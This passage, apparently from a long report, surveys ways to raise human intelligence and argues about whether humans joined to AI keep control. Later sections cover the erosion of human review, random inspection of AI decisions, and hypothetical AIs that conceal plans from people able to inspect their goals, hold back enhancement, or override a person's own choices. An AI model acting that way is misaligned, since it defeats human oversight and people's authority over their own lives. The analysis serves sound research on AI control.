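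Researchers can check how much of a score's accuracy remains when it is used to compare siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) did this with non-identical British twins. Among unrelated adults, someone one standard deviation higher on the score was, on average, 0.30 standard deviations higher in general cognitive ability. Between twins, the difference was 0.15. Using this score to choose among ten embryos would therefore gain about 2.4 IQ points, rather than the 4.9 that the results for unrelated people would suggest.

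A newer commercial score appears to do better. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings the equivalent figure was 0.36, which implies a gain of nearly 6 points from ten embryos. The siblings took a test of only 13 questions, which is a noisy measure of ability. Correcting for the noise raises the gain to about 7 points, and this is reasonable because genes affect a child's ability and not her luck on the day of the test. But the score's developers have a financial interest in it and have kept their algorithm secret, so nobody else can rebuild the score and confirm its accuracy. One peer reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless they disclosed the algorithm. The score is also less accurate for people without European ancestry, and its effect was about a third smaller among African Americans.

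The critic's essay argues that using any score of this type to choose among ten embryos could add at most six IQ points. It notes that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, thirty days apart, the results differ by eight points on average. The six-point limit may be slightly too low because it also comes from noisy tests. An average gain can also matter even if nobody could detect it in one child. If a whole generation gained five points and the spread of scores stayed the same, nearly three times as many people would score above 145.

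*SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, points out that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Embryo selection would thus add about as much as one or two decades of that rise, which left the alignment problem unsolved.

Children also take a long time to become researchers. An embryo chosen in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. Nobody has yet compared the predicted gains with the results in children who were selected as embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* concerns breast cancer, not IQ, but it advises against using polygenic screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because researchers haven't fully tested the scores in embryos.

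Selection would be far more powerful if biologists could repeat it without waiting for each generation to grow up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the technique in its present form in 2009. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and then choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less.

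Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the gain from five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos at under 65 IQ points, and the gain from ten rounds at under 130. These are upper limits, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. They also assume genetic scores that predict intelligence much better than any we have. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has produced a human baby this way. Cells kept in culture also pick up mutations. To avoid inbreeding, the programme would need many donors, so the child would be less closely related to the couple who raised it.

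### An IQ of 1,000

Selection can only choose among variants that the donors already have, but editing could in principle put every favourable variant into one embryo. In the Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, Stephen Hsu, a physicist and co-founder of Genomic Prediction, claims that such editing could raise intelligence by roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ above 1,000.

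Hsu estimated in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that about 10,000 genetic variants account for the normal variation in intelligence between people. If each variant were a coin toss, with heads adding the same small amount to intelligence, people would get 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Nearly everyone would have between 4,800 and 5,200. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above the average. No one has ever come close, because chance almost never produces such a result, but gene editing could change the variants one at a time.

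If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, and 100 standard deviations add about 1,060 points. Each coin then adds about a fifth of a point.

This calculation assumes that the effects add up, however many a person has. That is a fairly good approximation within the range of people who exist. Hsu reports that the largest part of the genetic variation in intelligence is additive, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that their score worked differently for people at its extremes. But nobody has seen a human even ten standard deviations above the average. The same calculation for height would produce a person nearly nine metres tall, whose bones could not support his weight. Presumably the brain has limits too, such as how much energy it can use and how large a head a mother can deliver.

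Selective breeding can push a trait far beyond its original range. Zuidhof and colleagues reported in 2014 that a modern breed of meat chicken weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957 raised on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure. Variants that raise intelligence might have hidden harms too, which might appear only when a person had thousands of them. Among children with ordinary combinations of variants, those with higher commercial scores tended to have slightly fewer attention and sleep problems. This is reassuring about small changes but is little evidence about enormous ones.

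A more immediate obstacle is that scientists mostly don't know which variants to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant may predict intelligence only because it sits near another variant that affects intelligence. This hardly matters when choosing embryos, because an embryo with the first variant usually has the second as well, but editing only the first would not raise intelligence.

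Hsu expected predictions of cognitive ability to improve suddenly once researchers had data on about a million genomes, which he thought would take around a decade. A study of more than a million people appeared in 2018, but Lin and colleagues estimated that the best predictions explained 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. This isn't quite a fair test of Hsu's forecast, because the study measured years of schooling and very few of its participants had taken a good intelligence test.

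The figure of 1,000 is also less meaningful than it looks. An IQ score measures how someone compares with other people, and nobody could write or calibrate a test for a mind so far beyond all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need an IQ anywhere near 1,000. In the coin model, about 450 correct edits would take an average embryo to an IQ of 195. That requires much less extrapolation than Hsu's claim, since a few people may have been born near that level. But nobody has yet edited a human embryo to improve its intelligence.

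### Where embryo editing stands

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. He tried to disable one gene but did not reproduce the natural mutation he was imitating. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried to use it in human embryos to correct a mutation that causes blindness. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and some cells then lost part or all of the cut chromosome. Newer tools called base editors reduce this danger by changing single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. But an edit may still reach only some of an embryo's cells, or change the wrong place in the genome. If each of 450 edits had even a 1 per cent chance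 of causing a harmful error, only about one embryo in a hundred would have no such errors.

Laws are as much an obstacle as biology. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. Britain bans it, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial.

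Some investors expect this to change. Preventive, an American company whose backers include Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be safe. It says it wants to prevent inherited disease. Correcting one well-understood mutation in a family that carries it is far easier to do, and to justify to a regulator, than raising intelligence.

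### Drugs and brain stimulation

A method that worked on living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Drugs are the easiest to test. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues combined the results of many trials in healthy adults. On average, methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a treatment for sleep disorders, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. Gains of this size in IQ would be about three points for methylphenidate and two for modafinil, but the tests mostly measured memory, attention and self-control, and the gains last only as long as the drug does.

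Better attention may not produce better solutions. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but the quality of their choices fell. People who had done well on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. The experiment was small, but solving knapsack problems is closer to research than remembering a list of words, and the results are a bad sign for giving stimulants to people who already excel.

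Supplements have not done much better. The reading-group notes report that Gwern would not have been surprised if creatine added three IQ points. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues tested this on 123 people in the largest such trial up to then. They estimated gains equivalent to about one IQ point on a reasoning test and two and a half on a memory test, but chance could explain both.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a less consistent record. Horvath and colleagues concluded in 2015 that a single session of weak direct current had no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people, though other reviewers have found small benefits. In 2022 Grover and colleagues stimulated people aged 65 to 88 with alternating current for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days, and their memory for word lists was still better a month later. That could be valuable for people whose memory is fading,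 but it doesn't show that stimulation would help a young mathematician reason better.

### Editing and adding to the adult brain

Editing the genes of adults could have larger effects, but nobody has tried to raise intelligence this way. Doctors can edit liver cells fairly easily because the tiny fat particles that carry the editing machinery tend to collect in the liver. Brain cells are much harder to reach, and a useful treatment would presumably have to change a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Many of the relevant gene variants probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in adults may have little effect.

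In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, a conversation with a writer who goes by mishka, Nathan Helm-Burger says he studied this kind of gene modification when he worked in neuroscience. He sees a lot of room for improving human intelligence, but thinks that radically enhancing adults this way almost certainly won't matter in the next ten years.

Another proposal is to add *brain organoids*, small clumps of neurons grown from human stem cells, to a person's brain. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) compares adding organoids with adding a brain-machine interface. He uses Φ for the capacity of an ordinary brain and assumes that either addition can increase the total without limit.

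His main argument, about consent, is that a person who has to approve decisions with her own brain can't properly consider more than Φ allows, however powerful the attached machine is. Living tissue would raise that limit, because it would become part of her brain. But he assumes that the threat to her identity grows with the amount of added tissue, so he recommends combining tissue and machinery.

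The argument about consent is good, and it resembles the doubts about high-speed interfaces. Kitamura's case for organoids is much weaker, because he measures nothing and assumes that extra tissue brings extra ability. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, so the way neurons connect clearly matters too, and nobody knows how to make an adult brain use new tissue well.

In 2022 Revah and colleagues transplanted human brain organoids into newborn rats, where they grew to fill about a third of one side of the cortex. The human neurons responded when the researchers touched the rats' whiskers, and activating the neurons with light could prompt the rats to seek a reward. In 2013 Han and colleagues put human glial cells, which support neurons, into newborn mice, and these mice later learned several tasks faster than ordinary ones. But adding these cells may not improve a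 human brain, which is already full of them. Both experiments also used newborn animals, whose brains could grow around the new tissue.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Emulation would replace living tissue with a simulation, but researchers would first have to map a brain's neurons and connections and work out how each part responds to its inputs. The simulation might not be cleverer than the original person. But if it ran a hundred times faster, it could do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, and its operators could make a thousand copies. A thousand fast copies of the best alignment researchers might help Yudkowsky and Soares's plan more than a few extra IQ points would, but the copies might all share the same blind spots.

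Brain mapping has progressed quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from it and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with recordings of many of the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos. Later that year, a team that included the Allen Institute simulated an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team filled in the wiring from general data, so the simulation was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

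A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1,400 terabytes to store images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.7 billion terabytes. Present methods also involve cutting the tissue into extremely thin slices, so the person would have to be dead.

Even a perfect wiring diagram may not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published one in 1986 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, yet nobody has reproduced everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next, how those strengths change as the animal learns, or what the chemicals that spread through its nervous system do. An emulation of a human brain that got these details slightly wrong might resemble a person with brain damage.

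Helm-Burger trusts emulations more than other combinations of humans and machines, as long as they obey the same biological rules as a living brain. He and mishka agree that an emulated person would be tempted to break those rules, since she could become far more capable by altering her own program. He thinks emulation is safer because it is progressing slowly, which will give people time to regulate it, but that it will arrive too late to help with the first dangerous AI systems.

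The table gives rough estimates for each method. For children, the dates assume that a researcher can do useful work from age 25. For iterated selection and embryo editing, they also assume that the technique becomes safe and legal by about 2035, which is optimistic.

| Method | Plausible gain | Earliest benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of ten embryos | 2 to 7 IQ points | Early 2050s | Weak scores and few embryos |
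| Iterated embryo selection | Tens of points in theory | Early 2060s | No reliable human eggs and sperm from stem cells |
| Embryo editing | About 20 points per 100 correct edits, if effects add up | Early 2060s | Unknown causal variants, editing errors and legal bans |
| Drugs and supplements | 0 to 3 points, often temporary | Now | Small effects, and possibly worse problem-solving |
| Brain stimulation | Small gains in memory for some people | Now | Inconsistent results |
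| Gene editing in adults | Unknown | Unlikely before the late 2030s | Reaching enough neurons after the brain has developed |
| Brain organoids | Unknown | No credible date | No evidence of better reasoning in humans |
| Whole-brain emulation | Much faster thinking and many copies | No credible date, probably decades | Scanning a human brain and modelling how it works |

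## Whether a human joined to an AI stays in control

Biological methods are unlikely to make anyone much more intelligent for decades. Vitalik Buterin proposes starting with the brains people already have, joining them to machines and tightening the connection as technology improves. A joined system might well keep pace with an AI that works alone. But it would be an alternative to rule by AI only if the human still affected what the system did.

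### From keyboards to uploaded minds

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, makes an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Unless a world government can find and stop every small group experimenting on its own computers, someone will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. It might think a thousand times faster than people do, and no group of humans working tools with their hands could hold its own against it.
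3. So cooperation between humans and computers has to go much deeper than it does now.
4. Brain interfaces are the natural first step. Biological improvements to the brain could follow, and eventually people might upload their minds and run on computers themselves.

A machine running at a thousand times human speed could do about eleven months of thinking while a minister slept on a decision for eight hours. Buterin hopes interfaces will cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. This would speed up the exchange but not the person's thinking. On his roadmap, a person probably gets close to machine speed only at the last stage.

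In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he wants this even if AI turns out to be safe, because people living alongside much cleverer machines would be "relegated to being pets". If a superintelligence is going to run the world, he would like it to be a human one. He expects merging to begin with better software for the keyboard and mouse, followed by eye tracking, a little brain scanning and then implants. He said he could be totally wrong about the route and that people should probably explore ten routes at once.

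By 2026 he was also proposing more immediate measures. Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a second-hand summary of one of his posts, reports that he still sees uploading or merging as a long-term possibility for those who want to keep up. For now, he wants people to run AI models on their own computers and use them to check software, because humans will never read all the code themselves. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses the risk of relying too much on automated systems. His proposal conflicts with this concern, because a person who has a model check what she can't check herself becomes dependent on it.

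### A bird in an aeroplane

Buterin's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a pure machine would fly faster from New York to London than a machine built around a bird that still did some of the work. The bird would only slow the machine down, and Wiblin expects a human joined to an AI to slow the AI down too. Companies and governments that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals would have the same reason to drop the human and let the AI run alone.

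Roman Yampolskiy likewise expects the unchanged human brain to become the bottleneck in a joined system, so that the human loses her part in its decisions. This can happen openly, if her employer takes away her right to approve them, or in effect, if she keeps that right but approves everything because she has no time to read it or doesn't know what to look for. Outsiders may not notice the second kind of loss, because her job title and formal powers stay the same.

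Buterin gave Wiblin two answers. One is that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the world often depends on playing political games, which humans evolved to do. This might keep people useful for some years, but a superintelligence would by definition have better social skills than the best human politicians. The other is that engineers already build AI around humans, because they train it on huge amounts of human text and video. But that only shows that human data helped to build the AI, not that the AI needs a human once it is built, just as a plane doesn't need a bird to fly it even if its designers learned from birds.

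He also conceded that in any remaining competition, the side that handed all its decisions to machines would win. Uploading may not end this pressure. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of uploaded humans who copy themselves until they have no time or money to spare. Buterin wondered whether only uploads that became less and less conscious could keep paying for the computers they ran on. He said that his first instinct in such a world might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

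Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with cyborg horses is about timing. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as any racing car, but argue that it would not arrive before the car or at around the same time, even if work on it began twenty years earlier. If timing is the only problem, slowing AI down would help by giving the horse time to catch up. Slowing AI down would not answer Wiblin, however, because the finished cyborg might run even faster without the horse.

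### Eleven seconds instead of one

How much a human slows a joined system depends on how often it has to wait for her. Suppose an AI completes a task in 1,000 steps of a millisecond each, which takes one second. A person then reviews ten of the steps and spends a second on each:

1,000 × 0.001 s + 10 × 1 s = 11 s

She has reviewed only one step in a hundred, but the task now takes eleven times as long. A rival that skips the reviews can do eleven tasks in the same time.

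Faster machines make the human's delay matter more. If each step took a tenth of a millisecond, the rival would need 0.1 seconds and the reviewed system 10.1, so the rival would be 101 times as fast. A brain interface that halved the time for each review would cut the original eleven seconds to six. A one-second review is also long enough only for simple checks, such as noticing that a picture is upside down, and too short for judging a contract.

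The AI could carry on while she reviewed its steps, and she could reverse any mistakes afterwards. But it would produce ten steps for review every second while she dealt with one, so after an hour she would have 32,400 waiting. To keep up, she could review only one step in a thousand.

The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that the AI waits only for the human. If a clinical trial takes two years, spending a week reviewing the plan adds only about 1 per cent to the total time. In share trading or computer security, a delay of one second may decide who wins. Competition will therefore push people out of some decisions much sooner than others.

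### What people added to chess computers

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, probably because the computers removed much of his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating some teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the computers.

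People could still help then by recognising long-term plans that the programs missed and choosing between programs that disagreed. As late as 2014, 17 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, human–computer teams reportedly won 53 games in one such tournament, against 42 for computers playing alone.

Chess programs have since become so strong that it is hard to see what the human contributes. In official correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use computers, which is about as favourable to the human as chess can be. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. This doesn't prove that the humans add nothing, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw.

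A correspondence chess player can reject any move his computer suggests, so he has full formal control over his play, but he rarely has a good reason to reject one. A government that relied on a superintelligence might be in the same position, except that in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

### When the AI is better than its partner

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments on human–AI teams. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

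Working together improved on the humans' performance when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human usually made the result worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

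Human review can make an AI's decisions worse. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but also overrules 40 of its correct decisions. Together they get 930 right, 20 fewer than the AI alone. If the AI improves until it makes only ten mistakes, the reviewer can correct ten at most, but she may still overrule about 40 correct decisions. To be useful, she has to become much better at knowing when to leave the AI's decisions alone.

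Later studies in medicine have mixed results. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 did only slightly better than those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial on how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, partly because they left out important details. All these studies used models that are now old, and training might improve how people and models work together. But better models leave less for the human to add.

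These experiments mostly used tasks with known right answers, so researchers could tell when people were wrong to depart from the AI's advice. In politics, people might overrule an AI because they disagree with its aims, and staying in control may then mean scoring lower by the AI's standards. The experiments suggest that organisations will be tempted to remove human reviewers, but can't show that doing so would be right. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found signs that human-AI teams do better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of their results concerned creative tasks.

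### A software company that doubled its output

Short experiments can't show what happens to human reviewers as AI takes over more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

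The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
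| Share reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the reviewers as a group were doing more of this work than before, but the AI's output had grown faster.

Both ways Yampolskiy expects humans to lose their role appear here. Nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review, and people approved about half without commenting. Some of those people may have read the code carefully, but the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

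The software didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of the errors, or the human reviewers had never caught many. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. A change can also work well even if nobody at the company understands it, which matters more for control than for quality.

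The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Evidence from public software projects mostly shows a similar but smaller effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, perhaps because a few very prolific people accounted for it. The rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, fell below 30 per cent, although it was only about 50 per cent before such tools were in use.

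*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code probably know it less well than core members do, yet their AI-assisted pull requests passed faster and with less scrutiny. In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 78 per cent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

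### Setting aims without approving steps

People might keep control without approving individual steps. A rider can't run as fast as her horse, but she decides where it goes. Likewise, humans could tell a superintelligence what they want and let it choose the method. It would then need to consult them only occasionally, so they would hardly slow it down.

Buterin described something similar when he talked about making pictures with AI. To get the picture he wants, he may go through twenty rounds of rejecting a result, erasing part of it and asking again. He doesn't know how the program produces each version, and he doesn't need to, because he can see whether he likes it.

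People often can't see what is wrong with a policy the way they can with a picture. Suppose a town council asks an AI to reduce the risk of flooding. The AI could raise the river wall, which would flood a village downstream more often, or demolish the lowest street. The council's aim doesn't determine which to do, and the choice is political even though it looks like an engineering detail. The council would keep control only if the AI recognised such choices, brought them to the council and described them fairly. This reply to the bottleneck objection therefore depends on alignment having largely succeeded.

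Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses a self-driving car to show how much can depend on the way a machine interprets an order. When a passenger says, "Please stop the car!", a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and might take him to a gym because it predicts that the exercise would do him good. The passenger's orders matter less with each successive kind of control, although he may well be better off.

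Random inspections would give people some protection without much delay. If inspectors check 300 decisions chosen at random from a million and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty. But that could still leave nearly 10,000 faulty decisions, and one of those might be a disaster. The AI must also be unable to guess which decisions will be checked, and inspectors must be able to recognise a bad one. Uplift could help them do that, even if no human ever worked at the AI's speed.

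### Slowing AI to a pace people can review

The other reply is that governments could require human review, so that nobody gains an advantage by skipping it. Figures from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much output this would sacrifice. If the company had still required human comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, the number of comments its reviewers wrote would have allowed output to rise by about two-thirds, whereas it more than tripled. A company would be much more likely to accept that loss if its competitors faced the same rule.

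Legally requiring a human in the system would also not be enough, because the human could approve everything without reading it. The law would have to limit how much each reviewer handles, or test whether she can explain what she approved. With a superintelligence, such a test would have much the same drawback as Danaher's legal limits on opaque systems.

By autumn 2026, some leaders of AI companies were asking for slower development. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, but the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubts that the call is sincere. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, rejecting a "handover"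 of society to AI and saying that the whole industry probably has to change course to avoid one. None of this requires companies to keep their human reviewers.

Buterin sees dangers in enforcing such a rule. He told 80,000 Hours that an international body strong enough to stop people from building superintelligence would attract factions eager to use it for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. He also pointed out that a delay only gives people more time, which he wants them to use to develop technologies that strengthen humans, including brain interfaces. He hopes a large brain-interface industry would have financial reasons to argue against AI that is fully separate from humans.

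His case for merging starts from the claim that only a very powerful world government could stop everyone from building superintelligence. But if some developers can build AI that works without humans, and such AI beats joined systems, then people who merge will still lose unless someone stops those developers. So merging doesn't remove the need for the coordination he considers so difficult and dangerous.

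Buterin's best solution is to make speed matter less. He wants engineers to focus on technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against engineered diseases, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped to protect it from much stronger neighbours. If defence were easy enough, a society of humans and humans joined to AI could survive beside faster machines without having to beat them. This assumes that a superintelligence wouldn't find attacks the defenders hadn't considered. Buterin admits that advances on either side could suddenly change the balance between attack and defence. For example, defences against biological diseases might not stop nanotechnology weapons.

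## Whether a superintelligent AI would choose to raise human intelligence

If people can't make themselves much more intelligent in time, and joining an AI mostly slows the AI down, they may have to rely on a superintelligence to raise their intelligence. It would probably be better at this than any human laboratory, but it might never choose to do it, even if it knew exactly how.

Its choice would depend on its goals. Let *V* be how much uplift would advance those goals and *C* what it would cost in time and resources. Let *p* be the chance that enhanced humans would get in the AI's way, and *L* how much the AI would lose if they did. It has a reason to go ahead only if

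*V* > *C* + *pL*

Nobody can measure these quantities for a machine that doesn't exist, but the inequality helps show why AIs with different goals would treat humans differently.

### An AI with no interest in people

For an AI whose goals have nothing to do with humans, *V* is close to zero. Suppose it wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It could run more copies of itself instead of enhancing a million mathematicians, who would still need food, sleep and a reason to care about pi. Yudkowsky points out that an AI can hurt people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. Leaving people alive already takes resources that such an AI could put toward its goal, and enhancing them would take more. Caplan, the economist who debated Estlund, published a list of Yudkowsky's claims with his own replies, and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

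The risk of creating rivals depends on how far ahead the AI is. An AI only slightly more capable than humans would have good reason to fear people who caught up with it. A vastly more capable AI would have little to fear from them, but it would also have even less use for their help. So an indifferent AI has no good reason to raise human intelligence in either case.

The AI might train people for a while if it needed human workers to build its factories. But it would presumably teach them only what the job required, and would stop when robots became cheaper. It would be especially unlikely to teach them how to inspect its goals. People who could only check its work might still notice what it was planning, so even a small increase in human intelligence could be dangerous to it.

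An AI that shared human goals, but suspected it might have misunderstood some of them, would see that same ability as an advantage. If people found a mistake and stopped the AI, they would be helping it get what it wanted. For this AI, the chance of human interference adds to *V* and is no longer only a disadvantage.

### Why humans have not uplifted chimpanzees

Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees and have made no serious effort to close the gap. This is some evidence that intelligent beings don't necessarily want to share their intelligence. Even people who are very fond of chimpanzees usually want to protect their forests rather than make them more intelligent.

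However, humans wouldn't know how to uplift a chimpanzee if they wanted to. The nearest experiments have been on monkeys. In 2019 Shi and colleagues reported putting copies of a human gene involved in brain development into rhesus monkeys. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, and the five that survived did better than ordinary monkeys on a test of short-term memory. In 2020 Heide and colleagues gave marmoset fetuses a gene found only in humans, and the outer layer of their brains grew larger. The researchers did not let the animals be born, because they couldn't foresee how the gene would affect them. A careful AI might hold back from enhancing humans for the same reason, even if it cared about them.

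The comparison also leaves out how the AI comes to exist. Chimpanzees didn't design humans or choose what humans would care about, and they can't ask us to educate them. If they had built us and given us a strong desire to help them, we might now spend a large part of our income on their education. So the analogy is fairly good if the AI's makers failed to give it the goals they wanted, but poor if they succeeded.

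Humans control how farm animals live and breed, so these animals may be a warning of what could happen to people under an AI. Farmers have mostly selected for meat, wool and a calm temperament. Domestic pigs and sheep have smaller brains than wild relatives of the same size, although no farmer was trying to shrink them. An AI that found calm people easier to look after might have a similar effect on humans over many generations without meaning them any harm.

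### Who may command an obedient AI

An obedient AI would raise human intelligence if someone with authority over it told it to. Developers already write rules about whose instructions current models should follow, but they haven't had to decide who may order an AI to change the brains of a country's population.

If one ruler commanded the AI, the inequality would apply to him. He would gain from cleverer scientists but lose if cleverer citizens removed him from power. Slave owners faced a similar choice. A slave who could read was often more useful, but in the early 1830s several American states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, largely because owners feared rebellion. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have even less reason to take the risk, because the AI could do the scientists' work. He might enhance a few loyal officials and keep finding reasons to delay enhancing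 everyone else.

The AI's makers might also secretly build in an override so that it obeyed only them. Goertzel (2011) considers this worry in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* and replies that anyone who suspected an override might capture the makers and torture them for the password. That risk gives the makers reason to worry but does little to reassure anyone else. His other suggestion, to develop the AI through an open, international and democratic process, is more promising.

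A fairer rule would let each adult ask for her own enhancement and nobody else's. But people who would rather stay as they are might then have to enhance themselves to keep their jobs, and someone might ask for more intelligence to dominate his neighbours. The AI could refuse such requests only if its makers had given it some standard besides obedience.

People might also never ask an AI to raise their intelligence. An obedient AI answers questions but has no reason of its own to tell people that they can no longer answer those questions themselves. Few people will miss that ability if the AI does its work well.

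### An AI that wants people to be happy

An AI that maximised human welfare might still see little point in making people more intelligent. In a 2012 study of 6,870 adults in England, Ali and colleagues found that people with IQs below 100 were the least happy. But income, health, anxiety and needing help with everyday tasks accounted for about half of the link between IQ and happiness. A superintelligence could deal with many of those problems directly, without anyone having to understand anything new.

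It might also refuse risky requests. Suppose a woman wants an operation that would let her follow the AI's plans. By the AI's measure, the operation would raise her welfare for the rest of her life by 5 per cent if it worked, but there is a one in ten chance that it would kill her. The expected change is

0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 100% = −5.5%

so the AI says no. She may still want the operation, because she cares about understanding her situation as well as about how pleasant her life is. People take serious risks for things they value in this way. Roughly one in a hundred of those who climb above base camp on Everest dies there, and others pay tens of thousands of dollars for the chance to try. A strict welfare maximiser would probably close the mountain.

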